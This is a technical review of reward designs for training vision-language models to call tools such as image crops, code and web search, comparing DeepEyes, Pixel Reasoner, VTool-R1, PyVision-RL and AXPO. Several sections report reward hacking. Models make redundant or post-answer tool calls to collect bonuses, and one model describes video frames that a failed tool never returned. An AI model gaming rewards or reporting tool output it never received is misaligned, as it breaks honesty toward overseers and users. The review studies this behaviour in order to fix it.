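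In the last filter, Zheng and colleagues preferred questions that the model got wrong from the whole image but right when they gave it a crop of the correct region. They applied this filter only to the visual search questions, although the model could also crop charts and earn the bonus. The model had no tool for the reasoning questions, according to the documentation for a port of Zheng and colleagues' code to the training library ms-swift.

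When the model was trained on visual search questions alone, filtering raised its score from 86.9% to 91.6% on V* and from 68.9% to 74.1% on HR-Bench 4K. But training on visual search alone lowered its score on the mathematics test MathVerse from 45.6% to 41.3%. With all three kinds of question, the score was 47.3%.

### The conditional bonus

Zheng and colleagues pay the tool bonus only when the answer is correct:

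$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{tool}} & \text{if the answer is correct and the model called the tool at least once,}\\ R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{format}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An unconditional bonus would pay for any call, even when the answer is wrong.

The ms-swift port counts the images in a rollout to decide whether a tool call took place. If there is more than one, the model must have received a crop. A rollout with a malformed call has only the original image, so it gets no bonus. Relax's version weights accuracy at 0.8, format at 0.2 and the tool bonus at 1.2, so the bonus counts for more than a correct answer.

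The table below applies these weights to a group of four correctly formatted rollouts, with advantages in brackets. The unconditional column assumes the same weight of 1.2.

| Rollout | No bonus | Unconditional bonus | Conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a call | 0.8 (+1.00) | 2.0 (+1.39) | 2.0 (+1.59) |
| Right, without a call | 0.8 (+1.00) | 0.8 (−0.28) | 0.8 (+0.12) |
| Wrong, with a call | 0 (−1.00) | 1.2 (+0.28) | 0 (−0.86) |
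| Wrong, without a call | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.39) | 0 (−0.86) |

With the unconditional bonus, a wrong answer with a crop gets a higher reward than a right answer without one, and the update makes the right answer less likely. The conditional bonus corrects this, but a right answer without a crop still gets almost no encouragement, far less than a right answer with one.

### Three phases of training

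Zheng and colleagues describe three phases in the 80 training steps, based on the visual search questions, for which they know the target's location.

- **Steps 0 to 20.** The model calls the tool because its instructions mention it, and the number of calls rises. Its boxes overlap little with the targets. Responses first grow longer, then shorten sharply from about step 8 as the model drops wordy descriptions of the image and of what it plans to do.
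- **Steps 20 to 45.** The model crops very often. Accuracy and box overlap both rise, and responses become longer again.
- **Steps 45 to 80.** The model makes fewer calls and writes less, while accuracy and overlap stay high.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the last phase as selective use, in which the model crops only when it needs to. But the model may instead have learned to crop once on every question, since it gets the full bonus for one call and nothing more for a second. Dong and colleagues list DeepEyes at an average of 1.0 tool calls per training sample, which is consistent with one call per question but also with a mixture of direct answers and repeated crops.

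### What happened without the bonus

Zheng and colleagues repeated the training with no bonus and with an unconditional bonus. In a separate run they trained the model on the same questions with text-only reasoning and no tool.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 | – |
| Text-only reasoning | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 | No tool available |
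| Tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 | Fell until it stopped |
| Tool, unconditional bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 | Stayed at a basic level |
| Tool, conditional bonus (DeepEyes) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 | Rose during training |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a bonus is essential and that it should depend on a correct answer. The evidence for the condition is fairly weak. Requiring a correct answer for the bonus added 2.7 points on V*, 3.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 0.8 on HR-Bench 8K. V* has only 191 questions, so 2.7 points is five questions.

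The evidence in favor of a bonus comes largely from the HR-Bench scores of the run without one, and these scores are odd. That model had stopped using the tool by the end, so it should perform much like the model trained without a tool. On V* it does, with scores of 87.4% and 88.5%. But on HR-Bench 4K it scores 22 points below the model trained without a tool, and 15 points below the untrained model.

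Chance in the choice of test questions is too small to explain this. HR-Bench 4K has 200 distinct questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The figures also don't fit a misprint that reported only the harder half of the benchmark, the questions about several objects, although 53.4% and 55.4% would be typical scores for that half. Each half has 400 items, so its score must be a multiple of 0.25 points, and neither figure matches one after rounding. Both match possible scores over all 800 items.

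The tool instructions might have confused a model that no longer used the tool. *DeepEyesV2* found that such instructions can lower an untrained model's accuracy on V* by almost 15 points, but this model's V* score is fine. A better clue may be that it does slightly better on the 8K images than on the 4K ones, whereas the text-only model scores almost 15 points lower on the 8K images. If small details were the main obstacle, the larger images should be harder. A problem that affects both image sizes equally, such as answers that break off or that the scoring program cannot read, would better fit the pattern, though the published results do not settle the cause.

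A similar experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that the low score is an exception. They trained the same starting model with tools available and rewarded only the answer and format, but used different training questions. The model scored 92.2% on the single-object half of HR-Bench 4K and 57.9% on the other half, an average of about 75%, which matches both DeepEyes and its text-only counterpart. Leaving out the bonus therefore does not generally cause a large drop on HR-Bench, and the 22-point difference is poor evidence of how much a bonus helps.

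The text-only run is a better comparison. DeepEyes beats it by three questions on V* and by 11.8 points on HR-Bench 8K, but not on HR-Bench 4K. Most of the 8K gain comes from questions about a single object, where DeepEyes scores 86.8% and the text-only model 69.3%. The untrained model scores 78.8% on these questions, so text-only training made it worse at them. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no images of that size. A model that can crop can avoid the problem by examining a very large picture in pieces.

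### Paying for a crop that nobody needed

The conditional bonus requires a correct answer and a tool call, but the answer does not have to depend on the call. Suppose the model can see at once that a car is red. It earns 0.8 for saying so immediately, but 2.0 for saying so after cropping a patch of sky.

A bonus for calling the tool has the strongest effect on easy questions. Without the bonus, a group in which every answer is right has equal rewards, so every advantage is zero. With the bonus, training on the same group pushes the model to call the tool. If all eight rollouts are right and seven of them cropped the image, the one that answered directly gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as the only wrong answer in a group of eight would get without the bonus. A smaller bonus would not reduce this penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks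 in proportion to the bonus.

The bonus can even pay for calls that do harm. Let $p_c$ be the chance of a correct answer with a call and $p_d$ the chance without one. With Relax's weights, calling earns more on average when

$$2.0\,p_c>0.8\,p_d,\qquad\text{that is, when } p_c>0.4\,p_d.$$

If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without the tool, calling it still earns more reward on average as long as accuracy with the tool is above 36%. With an accuracy reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.1, the threshold would be about 82%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a crop, and found that it increased both the gains and the harm from calling the tool.

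Dong and colleagues added the conditional bonus from DeepEyes to their answer reward. On scanned documents that they had rotated or flipped at random, where a rotation tool clearly helps, the score rose from 62.6 to 71.1. But accuracy fell from 92.2% to 84.3% on the single-object half of HR-Bench 4K, and from 89.5% to 80.3% on V* questions about the relative position of two objects. The model made more calls, but many were redundant, and it often wrote its answer before it called the tool. Dong and colleagues call this reward hacking. A call made after the answer earns the full bonus even though it cannot have informed the answer.

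Mao and colleagues tried a smaller bonus of 0.2 for every correct rollout that used a tool without an execution error. V* accuracy stayed at 77.0% after reinforcement learning, and the model redisplayed unmodified images and made needless rotations and flips. When they instead gave the bonus only on questions where they had measured a benefit from tools, and raised it where the benefit was clearest, V* accuracy reached 85.9%. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) reports similar behaviour in CodeVision, a model that edits images with code. Without penalties for superfluous actions, it learned to take steps such as rotating an image that was already upright.

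These results are consistent if the value of a conditional bonus depends on the questions. DeepEyes filtered its largest set of questions for cases where a crop helps, so a call that earned the bonus was more likely to have been useful. On unfiltered questions, the same bonus also rewards many calls that don't help. Pixel Reasoner instead uses a curiosity bonus, which rewards calls only while they are rare.

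### VTool-R1 and a reward for the answer alone

In *VTOOL-R1*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that a model can learn to use tools without any bonus. The model can edit a picture of a chart or table with tools that highlight a column, cover irrelevant rows with white, or draw a red box around a bar, and then read the edited image. The reward is 1 if a language-model judge accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. There is no format reward, because worked examples in the prompt show the model how to lay out its response.

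| Model size | Charts: direct answer, untrained | Charts: tools, untrained | Charts: tools, trained | Tables: direct answer, untrained | Tables: tools, untrained | Tables: tools, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51.8 | 24.6 | 64.0 | 41.3 | 24.3 | 57.9 |
| 7B | 76.2 | 53.4 | 80.7 | 64.7 | 41.1 | 71.7 |
| 32B | 88.0 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 76.0 | 84.5 |

Tool use did not rise steadily. The models called tools often at first, as the prompt had shown them, and later became more selective.

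Wu and colleagues also tried rewards like those in DeepEyes but got the opposite result. When they penalised failed calls, the model stopped calling tools altogether. When they added a reward for a successful call followed by a correct answer, the model learned to make calls that counted as successful but contributed nothing, even after they made the criteria stricter. A call counted as successful if the code ran without an error and returned a valid image, so even a useless edit could qualify.

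Zheng and colleagues found that tool use died out without a bonus in DeepEyes, but Wu and colleagues found that it survived in VTool-R1. One likely reason is that the two methods train different tokens. In VTool-R1, a rollout with a tool call contains one response that requests the edit and a second that answers after seeing the result. Wu and colleagues apply the update only to the second. If the answer is wrong, the update makes that answer less likely but does not directly penalise the call. In DeepEyes, the same advantage applies to everything the model wrote, so a wrong answer after a bad crop also makes cropping less likely. The call rate in VTool-R1 can still change, because a direct answer is also a final response and becomes more common when direct answers do well.

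The tools in VTool-R1 are also easier to use. The prompt contains the names of the rows and columns, and a program supplies their coordinates, so the model can write "Year" where DeepEyes would have to place a box. The worked examples show complete calls and include a question that needs none. The model may act only once, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. A bonus for using a tool is less necessary when the tool rarely fails. *Thinking with Programming Vision*, where the model can write much more varied code, found that a simple outcome reward was not enough.

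Wu and colleagues also kept a small penalty for drifting from the starting model's probabilities, while Zheng and colleagues set that penalty to zero. The penalty could have slowed any decline in tool use, and accuracy had levelled off after only about 50 steps. Because the two projects differ in all these respects, their results do not show which difference mattered most.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as success. Dong and colleagues report that VTool-R1 averaged 0.3 tool calls per training sample, so the model still used tools, but probably not on most samples. Its accuracy gains could come largely from better direct answers, since text-only training raised the V* score in *DeepEyes* by 17 points. Training a model without tools on the same charts and tables would have separated this effect from that of tool use, but Wu and colleagues did not do so. At 32B, where the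 untrained model already reads charts and tables well, the trained model with tools scores one to two points lower than the untrained model answering directly.

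## Why do models stop calling tools during training?

For each question, GRPO compares rollouts that called a tool with rollouts that did not. Early in training, a model often calls the tool badly and gets questions wrong that it could have guessed correctly without it. Training then makes calls rarer, so the model gets less practice and may drop the tool before it has learned to use it well. This probably explains why the model in *DeepEyesV2* stopped writing code, and why the model in *DeepEyes* stopped cropping in the run without a bonus.

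### How a useful tool loses the comparison

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. In two rollouts it crops the image, misses the target and answers wrongly. In the other six it answers directly, and three of those answers are right.

| Rollouts | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, wrong answer | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Direct, right answer | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Direct, wrong answer | 3 | 0 | −0.77 |

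The update makes the two tool calls less likely. The direct rollouts have an average advantage of +0.26, so answering directly becomes more likely overall. If one of the two crops had led to a right answer, both approaches would have been right half the time, and the update would not have favoured either.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of rollouts in the group that call the tool, $p_c$ their accuracy, and $p_d$ the accuracy of the direct rollouts. The average advantage of a tool-using rollout is

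$$\bar A_{\text{call}}=\frac{(1-q)(p_c-p_d)}{\sigma}.$$

Whether training pushes the model toward or away from tool calls depends only on whether calls or direct answers are more accurate. If a tool never fails and never helps, the two accuracies are equal and there is no pressure either way. Easy questions therefore suppress tool use only when some calls fail, because the model would usually answer correctly without the tool, so a call can lose a right answer but can rarely improve the result.

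Early in training, rollouts that call a tool can be correct much less often than those that don't. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B instructions for two new tools, one that crops images and one that selects frames from a video. The model called them in 20.2% of its training rollouts. Of those rollouts, 40.6% had an execution error, another 36.2% ended in a wrong answer, and the remaining 23.2% were correct. Without a call, the model was correct 49.5% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the model tried the tools more often on hard questions, and that part would not affect GRPO, which compares only rollouts on the same question. But with execution errors in about 40% of the rollouts that call a tool, calling one is still a clear disadvantage on any question.

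Once tool calls become rare, training can't easily bring them back. Even if calls have become worthwhile by then, most groups of sampled responses will contain none to reinforce.

### When the decline does harm

A model may stop calling a tool because it can do the task without it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a model that called tools in about 20% of rollouts early in training and later stopped. It still scored 1.1 points higher than an otherwise identical model that could not use tools in training or testing, which scored 58.1%. The proposed explanation is that the early calls gave the model more varied attempts to learn from. A difference of 1.1 points could also come from ordinary variation between training runs, so the evidence for this explanation is weak, but in either case the model lost little by no longer calling tools.

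The loss in accuracy is much clearer when the answer is not in the image. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking models with Python, web search and a zoom tool. In one comparison, they applied GRPO to the 4B model without a cold start. On the web search test MMSearch, the share of rollouts with a tool call fell from 95.7% to 63.0%, and accuracy fell from 37.8% to 23.8%. This drop is not visible in the average accuracy over all nine tests, which rose slightly from 53.0% to 53.6%.

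Training does not always reduce tool use. The same training raised the 2B model's average call rate from 89.5% to 96.6% but lowered the 8B model's from 77.0% to 65.6%. One possible reason is that the 2B model, the smallest, answered so poorly without tools that it had less to gain from skipping them.

### Traces with deliberate mistakes

Su and colleagues call this problem a "learning trap", and they designed both stages of Pixel Reasoner to avoid it. Their cold start used 7,500 traces, of which 5,500 demonstrated tool use and 2,000 used only text. The tool traces came from photographs, videos and screenshots of web pages.

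At first, GPT-4o solved the questions with the tools, but some of its traces were misleading because it made a bad crop, ignored it and still reached the right answer. A model trained to imitate such traces would learn to ignore what a tool returns.

They therefore built the traces from a template. For each question they already knew where the evidence was, either from the dataset's labels or because GPT-4o had written the question about a chosen detail. GPT-4o described the whole image and, separately, the region with the evidence. A program joined the two descriptions with a tool call that used the known location, so the crop was sure to be in the right place, and added the answer at the end.

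To teach the model to recover from bad crops, Su and colleagues also put mistakes in. Among the image traces:

- 30% went straight to the right region.
- 20% first cropped one wrong region, and another 20% cropped two.
- 30% first cropped a region that contained the target but was far too large.

Ten percent of the video traces included an initial selection of irrelevant frames. The training loss masked the wrong tool calls, just as it masks tool results. The mistakes stayed in the model's context, so it learned to write the corrections that followed without learning to make the mistakes.

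### A bonus that disappears as calls become common

Reinforcement learning then used 15,000 questions with eight rollouts each. Su and colleagues wanted the model to maximise accuracy under two conditions. It should use a tool in at least a share $H$ of the rollouts on each question, and make at most $N$ calls in any one rollout. They turned these conditions into a reward:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+\alpha\,\max(H-c,\,0)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{tool}}+\beta\,\min(N-n,\,0).$$

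Here $c$ is the call rate among the rollouts on the question, $n$ is the number of calls in the rollout, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the rollout used a tool and 0 otherwise. The middle term is the curiosity bonus, and the last term penalizes extra calls.

The factor $\mathbf{1}_{\text{tool}}$ is essential because an equal penalty for all eight rollouts on a question would cancel out of the advantage, and the model would learn nothing from it. A standard method for constrained optimisation would have this problem, since it would subtract the same penalty from every rollout on a question with too few calls.

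With their settings of $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.05$, $H=0.3$ and $N=1$, the bonus in a group of eight is as follows.

| Rollouts with a call | Call rate | Bonus for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.25) = 0.025 |
| 3 or more | 37.5% or more | 0 |

Each call after the first costs 0.05, so a second call cancels more than half of even the largest bonus.

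A bonus this small cannot make up for wrong answers. In the earlier example, with two failed crops and three right direct answers, it changes the advantage of the failed crops only from −0.77 to −0.74. It matters far more when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because accuracy then gives no signal. If only one rollout uses a tool in such a group, its bonus of 0.0875 gives it an advantage of +2.65 under the standard GRPO formula. The bonus therefore acts mainly on questions where calling a tool made no difference to the answer. Unlike the bonus in DeepEyes, it does not require a correct answer, but it stops once three of the eight rollouts use a tool.

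Without the curiosity bonus, the call rate fell from about 55% to 0 in 240 training steps. With it, the rate fell for the first 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and began to rise after step 200, eventually reaching about 80%. The bonus is zero when the call rate is above 30%, so it cannot explain the rise beyond that level. Calls must have begun to improve accuracy by then, and Su and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between tool-using and direct rollouts narrowed during training. This is good evidence that the tool was worth keeping, and that the model needed many steps of practice with little reward before using it improved accuracy.

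### Three starting points

Su and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning from three different starting models.

Without a cold start, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's tool-call rate fell from about 20% to zero. The bonus was apparently available in this run too. If so, it was too small to offset the accuracy the model lost by calling tools.

One model's example traces contained only successful tool calls, so it had not learned how to respond to a failed one. It used the tools more often at first, but a growing share of its calls failed. In one published example, the frame-selection tool returned an error, and the model still described what the selected frames supposedly showed. In another, it mentioned the error, then answered from its first impression of the video.

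Su and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the model could get the curiosity bonus for a superficial call and the accuracy reward for an answer based on text reasoning. The bonus can explain superficial calls only on questions where few rollouts use a tool. On other questions, the reward did not discourage these calls, since it did not penalize a single failed call if the answer was right.

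**The full cold start.** The model trained on all the traces, including the corrections, increased its tool use without a high error rate.

Results on four tests show what each part contributed. TallyQA measures counting, MVBench covers video, and InfographicVQA covers posters and diagrams, with partial credit for answers that nearly match the correct text.

| Training | V* | TallyQA (complex) | MVBench | InfographicVQA |
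|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| Cold start only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 |
| Both stages, no curiosity bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no cold start | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Both stages, no correction traces | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner, full training | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |

The model trained without the bonus had stopped calling tools, but it still gained 10.7 points on V*, compared with 13.9 for the full model. The 3.2-point difference is about six questions. The full model leads on all four tests, by an average of 2.5 points, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be if we had only the V* result.

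The model without correction traces did worst of the four trained with reinforcement learning, averaging about two points less than the one that had stopped calling tools. A high call rate therefore doesn't by itself show that training succeeded, and calling tools without using the results can be worse than not calling them at all.

### Curiosity without coherence

*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) uses a wider set of tools than Pixel Reasoner, including ones that outline objects, track them through a video and read text. Its curiosity reward is also different. A small network predicts how the visual features will change after each tool call, and the model gets a higher reward when the prediction is wrong. Pixel Reasoner instead rewards any call while calls are rare.

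Curiosity alone increased the share of steps that were valid tool calls but made the steps less coherent. The model switched between tools without building on earlier results, which Zhou calls tool hopping. To discourage this, Zhou added a coherence reward for successive steps with similar content, and a light penalty for invalid calls and long chains. The combination gave the highest scores for both valid calls and coherent chains. With coherence but no curiosity, the model explored too little and repeated itself, and accuracy fell.

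Some of the improvement in coherence follows from how Zhou measured it, because the measure, like the reward, compares the content of successive steps, although it uses a separate image encoder. On a sample of 200 rollouts, the measure correlated with human ratings at 0.57, so it partly matches human judgment.

Zhou also repeated the Pixel Reasoner recipe on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on V* rose from 86.4% to 88.3%, a gain of 1.9 points compared with the original 13.9. Pixelis reached 89.2% after its own reinforcement learning. The newer model could already find most of the small details, so tool training had less room to improve accuracy.

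### Paying for every call

The bonuses in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner do not encourage a second call. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, wanted a model that keeps working with Python over many steps, and they call the usual decline "interaction collapse". If the answer is correct, their reward adds 0.1 for every call:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.1\,n\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}.$$

A correct answer gets a reward of 1.0 with no tool calls, 1.1 with one and 1.4 with four. Ten calls double the reward to 2.0.

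The model could learn to make unnecessary tool calls. Suppose all eight answers are correct, half after one call and half after four. The mean reward is 1.25, so the shorter solutions get a negative advantage even though they are just as correct. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways.

First, they do not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. The shorter solutions in this group have rewards 0.15 below the mean, so their advantage is −0.15, whereas dividing would make it −1.00. Without the division, the size of the bonus affects the advantage again.

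They also generate more groups than they need, remove broken rollouts and groups whose rewards are all equal, and train on the remaining groups whose rewards vary most. The rewards in the group above have a standard deviation of 0.15. A group with three right answers after one call each and five wrong answers ranks much higher, with a standard deviation of 0.53. This favours questions where rewards differ mainly because some answers are right and others wrong.

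The number of calls rose throughout training, along with accuracy on V*. Since the model was rewarded for making calls, the rise does not show that the extra calls helped. PyVision-RL's final 7B model scores 88.7% on V*, compared with 78.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 81.8% for DeepEyesV2. But Mini-o3, which has only image tools designed in advance, scores 88.2%. On HR-Bench, PyVision-RL's model is at most half a point ahead of DeepEyesV2. Its lead is larger in mathematics, where it scores 55.8% on MathVerse, compared with 52.7% for DeepEyesV2.

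For video tasks, Zhao and colleagues load the video into the Python environment but not into the model's input, so the model has to write code to view any frames. If it answers directly, it has to guess without seeing the video, so tool calls make its answers much more accurate, even without a bonus reward for using them. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in video, this model scores 44.0%, while a model with the same starting point and a fixed video-clipping tool scores 41.8%.

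Continued rewards for tool use may also be unnecessary once a model has the skill. Dong and colleagues rewarded tool use directly in a first stage of reinforcement learning, and rewarded only correct answers in a second. The model still made three to five tool calls per sample in the second stage, while a model that had skipped the first stage made about one.

### Trying the failed call again

A reward bonus for calling tools can keep calls frequent without making them better. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* found that a simple bonus mainly changed how often the model called the tool, and did not lead to lasting improvement on questions the model failed without it. Kang and colleagues' method, Agent Explorative Policy Optimization (AXPO), leaves the reward unchanged and changes which rollouts the model learns from.

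When ordinary GRPO was run after a cold start, the model used a tool in about 27% of rollouts at the first step, and the rate stayed between 20% and 35%. About 25% of the cold-start traces contained a tool call, so GRPO roughly preserved the rate of tool use that the model had learned by imitation.

Kang and colleagues also found that, on questions where at least one rollout used a tool, all the tool-using rollouts were wrong about 40% of the time. The corresponding figure for direct rollouts was about 25%. This does not prove that a single tool call is more likely to fail, because a group usually contains fewer tool-using rollouts than direct ones, and a smaller set is more likely to be all wrong by chance. If every rollout had a 50% chance of success, two would both fail 25% of the time, but six would all fail less than 2% of the time. Whatever the cause, no tool call receives a positive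 advantage on about 40% of these questions.

AXPO looks for these cases and gives the model another chance at the call:

1. It selects a group in which at least one rollout used a tool and all the tool-using rollouts were wrong.
2. It takes one of those rollouts and keeps the reasoning up to the point where the tool call begins.
3. The model writes four new continuations from there, each with its own tool call and answer.

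Retrying a tool call is useful only if the same reasoning can lead to different calls. Kang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from each of a set of failed rollouts and had a language model sort the calls by intent. The calls from each rollout had about three different intents on average, but for roughly 30% of rollouts they all had the same one. AXPO therefore prioritizes calls to which the model assigned low probability, because the model might make a different call on the next try. It limits the extra continuations to 25% of the normal number of rollouts.

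### Why restarting at the call should help

Kang and colleagues support the method with a short proposition. Let $q$ be the chance that a new rollout uses a tool, $p_{\text{tool}}$ the chance that a tool-using rollout succeeds, and $p$ the chance of success when the model restarts from the chosen point. If $p\ge q\,p_{\text{tool}}$, then for any number of attempts $N$,

$$1-(1-p)^N\;\ge\;1-(1-q\,p_{\text{tool}})^N.$$

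The left side is the chance of at least one successful tool-using rollout from $N$ restarts, and the right side is the chance from $N$ completely new rollouts. The inequality follows because $1-(1-p)^N$ increases with $p$.

Suppose the model uses a tool in 30% of rollouts and succeeds in 40% of those. A new rollout then has a 12% chance of using the tool and succeeding, and four new rollouts have a 40% chance of including at least one such success. Four restarts that each had a 40% chance of success would have an 87% chance of producing at least one. If each had only a 20% chance, that would fall to 59%.

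The condition is harder to guarantee than the inequality. Kang and colleagues point out that an average starting point meets it, because its chance of success is $p_{\text{tool}}$, which is larger than $q\,p_{\text{tool}}$. But AXPO chooses starting points where every tool-using rollout has just failed, so their chances are probably lower. If each restart had a 5% chance of success, four restarts would succeed at least once only 19% of the time, less often than four new rollouts. In practice AXPO recovered about 12% of the all-wrong sets at each step, so only experiments can settle whether restarts work better than new rollouts.

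### Separate credit for the reasoning and the call

If the original rollout failed and a restart succeeded, both begin with the same reasoning. Ordinary GRPO would penalise that reasoning in the first and reward it in the second. AXPO avoids this conflict by scoring the shared opening separately from what follows.

The four continuations form their own group, and their advantages apply only to the text the model wrote after the restart. If one of the four is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The shared reasoning before the restart is scored in the original group, with a reward of 1 if any continuation succeeded and 0 otherwise. The loss masks the original failed call and everything after it.

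In the example at the start of this section, two crops failed and three direct answers were right. If a restart from one of those crops succeeds, the reward for the reasoning that led to that crop changes from 0 to 1. The group then has four successes out of eight, and the advantage for that reasoning rises from −0.77 to +1.00.

This rule favours tool calls because the reasoning before a call gets full credit if any of four attempts succeeds, while a direct answer gets only one attempt. If each attempt after the reasoning has a 30% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 76% of the time. Training could therefore favour the call over a direct answer that is right 60% of the time. AXPO has no explicit tool bonus, but this rule works somewhat like one in the groups AXPO selects.

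### What AXPO improved

Kang and colleagues compared AXPO with GRPO after the same cold start, on nine tests of mathematics, fine visual detail and web search.

| | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GRPO | 50.7 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Accuracy, AXPO | 51.8 | 60.2 | 62.3 |
| At least one right answer in four, GRPO | 66.8 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| At least one right answer in four, AXPO | 69.6 | 74.1 | 75.8 |
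| Call rate, GRPO | 70.7 | 64.6 | 69.0 |
| Call rate, AXPO | 81.9 | 86.9 | 82.9 |

The 8B model trained with AXPO scores close to the untrained 32B model with tools, which gets 62.9%. It slightly exceeds the 32B model on the share of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts, which is 75.1% for the larger model. At 8B, AXPO improves on GRPO by an average of 2.9 points on tests of visual detail, 1.3 on search and 0.6 on mathematics.

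Additional computation does not seem to explain the improvement. Kang and colleagues compared several alternatives at 8B on four of the tests.

| Training after the cold start | Extra rollouts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 51.9 |
| GRPO with a penalty for tool calls | None | 46.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for tool calls | None | 50.8 |
| GRPO with twice as many rollouts | 100% | 52.4 |
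| AXPO, but with new rollouts instead of restarts | Up to 25% | 52.1 |
| AXPO | Up to 25% | 53.9 |

The fifth row directly tests the proposition, and restarting at the call scores 1.8 points higher. The third row also conflicts with the case for tool bonuses in *Pixel Reasoner* and *PyVision-RL*. Those projects started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whereas this model was newer and had already trained on 64,000 traces, so it may have depended less on a bonus to keep calling tools.

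These differences are small, and results can vary between training runs. Kang and colleagues repeated their evaluations, but that measures only how much one trained model's answers vary. When they removed one component of AXPO at a time, four of the five reduced versions scored below plain GRPO. The components may work only in combination, but a point or two of variation between training runs could produce the same pattern.

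The examples also differ in how much the tool contributed. One question asks for the number to the left of 1000 in a photograph of a Hong Kong street. The GRPO model mentioned zooming in but never did, and answered 999. The AXPO model zoomed in on a sign and answered 2563, but according to its reasoning, it had already read the number from the whole picture and zoomed in to confirm it. A search example is more convincing. To find the birth year of the mayor of a fashion designer's home city, the model had to identify the city and then look up its mayor. The GRPO model stopped after one search and guessed, while the AXPO model made the second search and found the year.

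More tool calls did not always improve accuracy. On DynaMath, a mathematics test, AXPO raised the 4B model's call rate from 27.7% to 96.2%, but accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4%.

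## How can a model learn when a tool is not needed?

Training that keeps tool calls frequent can also make a model call tools out of habit. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what a glove in a street-food photograph was made of. The agent wrote Python code that only reloaded and displayed the original photograph, then answered. A model with no tools answered correctly on its first attempt.

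A model may overuse a tool by cropping an object it has already recognised, repeating a search, or splitting one search into three. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts by text agents at GAIA, a test of long tasks with tools, and judged that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Calls that returned nothing new were the most common kind and did the least harm. Repeated calls were more strongly associated with wrong answers, partly because some agents kept repeating calls until they reached the limit.

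### What unnecessary calls cost

Guo and colleagues tested DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which also edits images with code. They ran each model once as released and once with instructions that forbade code, then compared the two answers to each question on which the model had called a tool.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
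| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Using tools turned about as many of DeepEyesV2's answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The model answered 61.6% of these questions correctly with tools and 61.7% without. Always making the right choice between using tools and answering without them would have raised its accuracy to 71.0%. That is an upper limit, since some answers would also change between two identical runs.

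Using tools only modestly increased the number of tokens the models generated. DeepEyesV2 generated 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 without, and Thyme generated 272 with tools and 259 without. But these counts exclude the tools' results, which stay in the model's input for every later turn. If each result is 1,000 tokens long, five calls add 5,000 tokens to the context, and the model processes 15,000 tokens of results in total because the first result is in its input five times, the second four times, and so on. Caching earlier computation reduces this repeated processing, although the results still take up space in the context.

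Tool calls also take time, because the model has to wait for each result, and web searches usually cost money. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues analysed 2,000 questions answered by MMSearch-R1, a model trained with GRPO to search the web. It searched unnecessarily on more than 30% of them and failed to search when it needed to on more than 10%, so just making it search less would not have fixed its behaviour.

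### Why a fixed penalty is hard to tune

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each of the $n$ calls in a rollout:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}-\lambda n.$$

If every rollout makes either one call or none, the average advantage of the rollouts with a call becomes

$$\bar A_{\text{call}}=\frac{(1-q)(p_c-p_d-\lambda)}{\sigma},$$

where $q$ is again the share of rollouts with a call, and $p_c$ and $p_d$ are the accuracies with and without one. Training favours the call only if it raises accuracy by more than $\lambda$. That sounds like a sensible price, but its effect depends heavily on the other rollouts in the group. The table gives the average advantage of calling in groups of eight, where four rollouts make one call and four make none.

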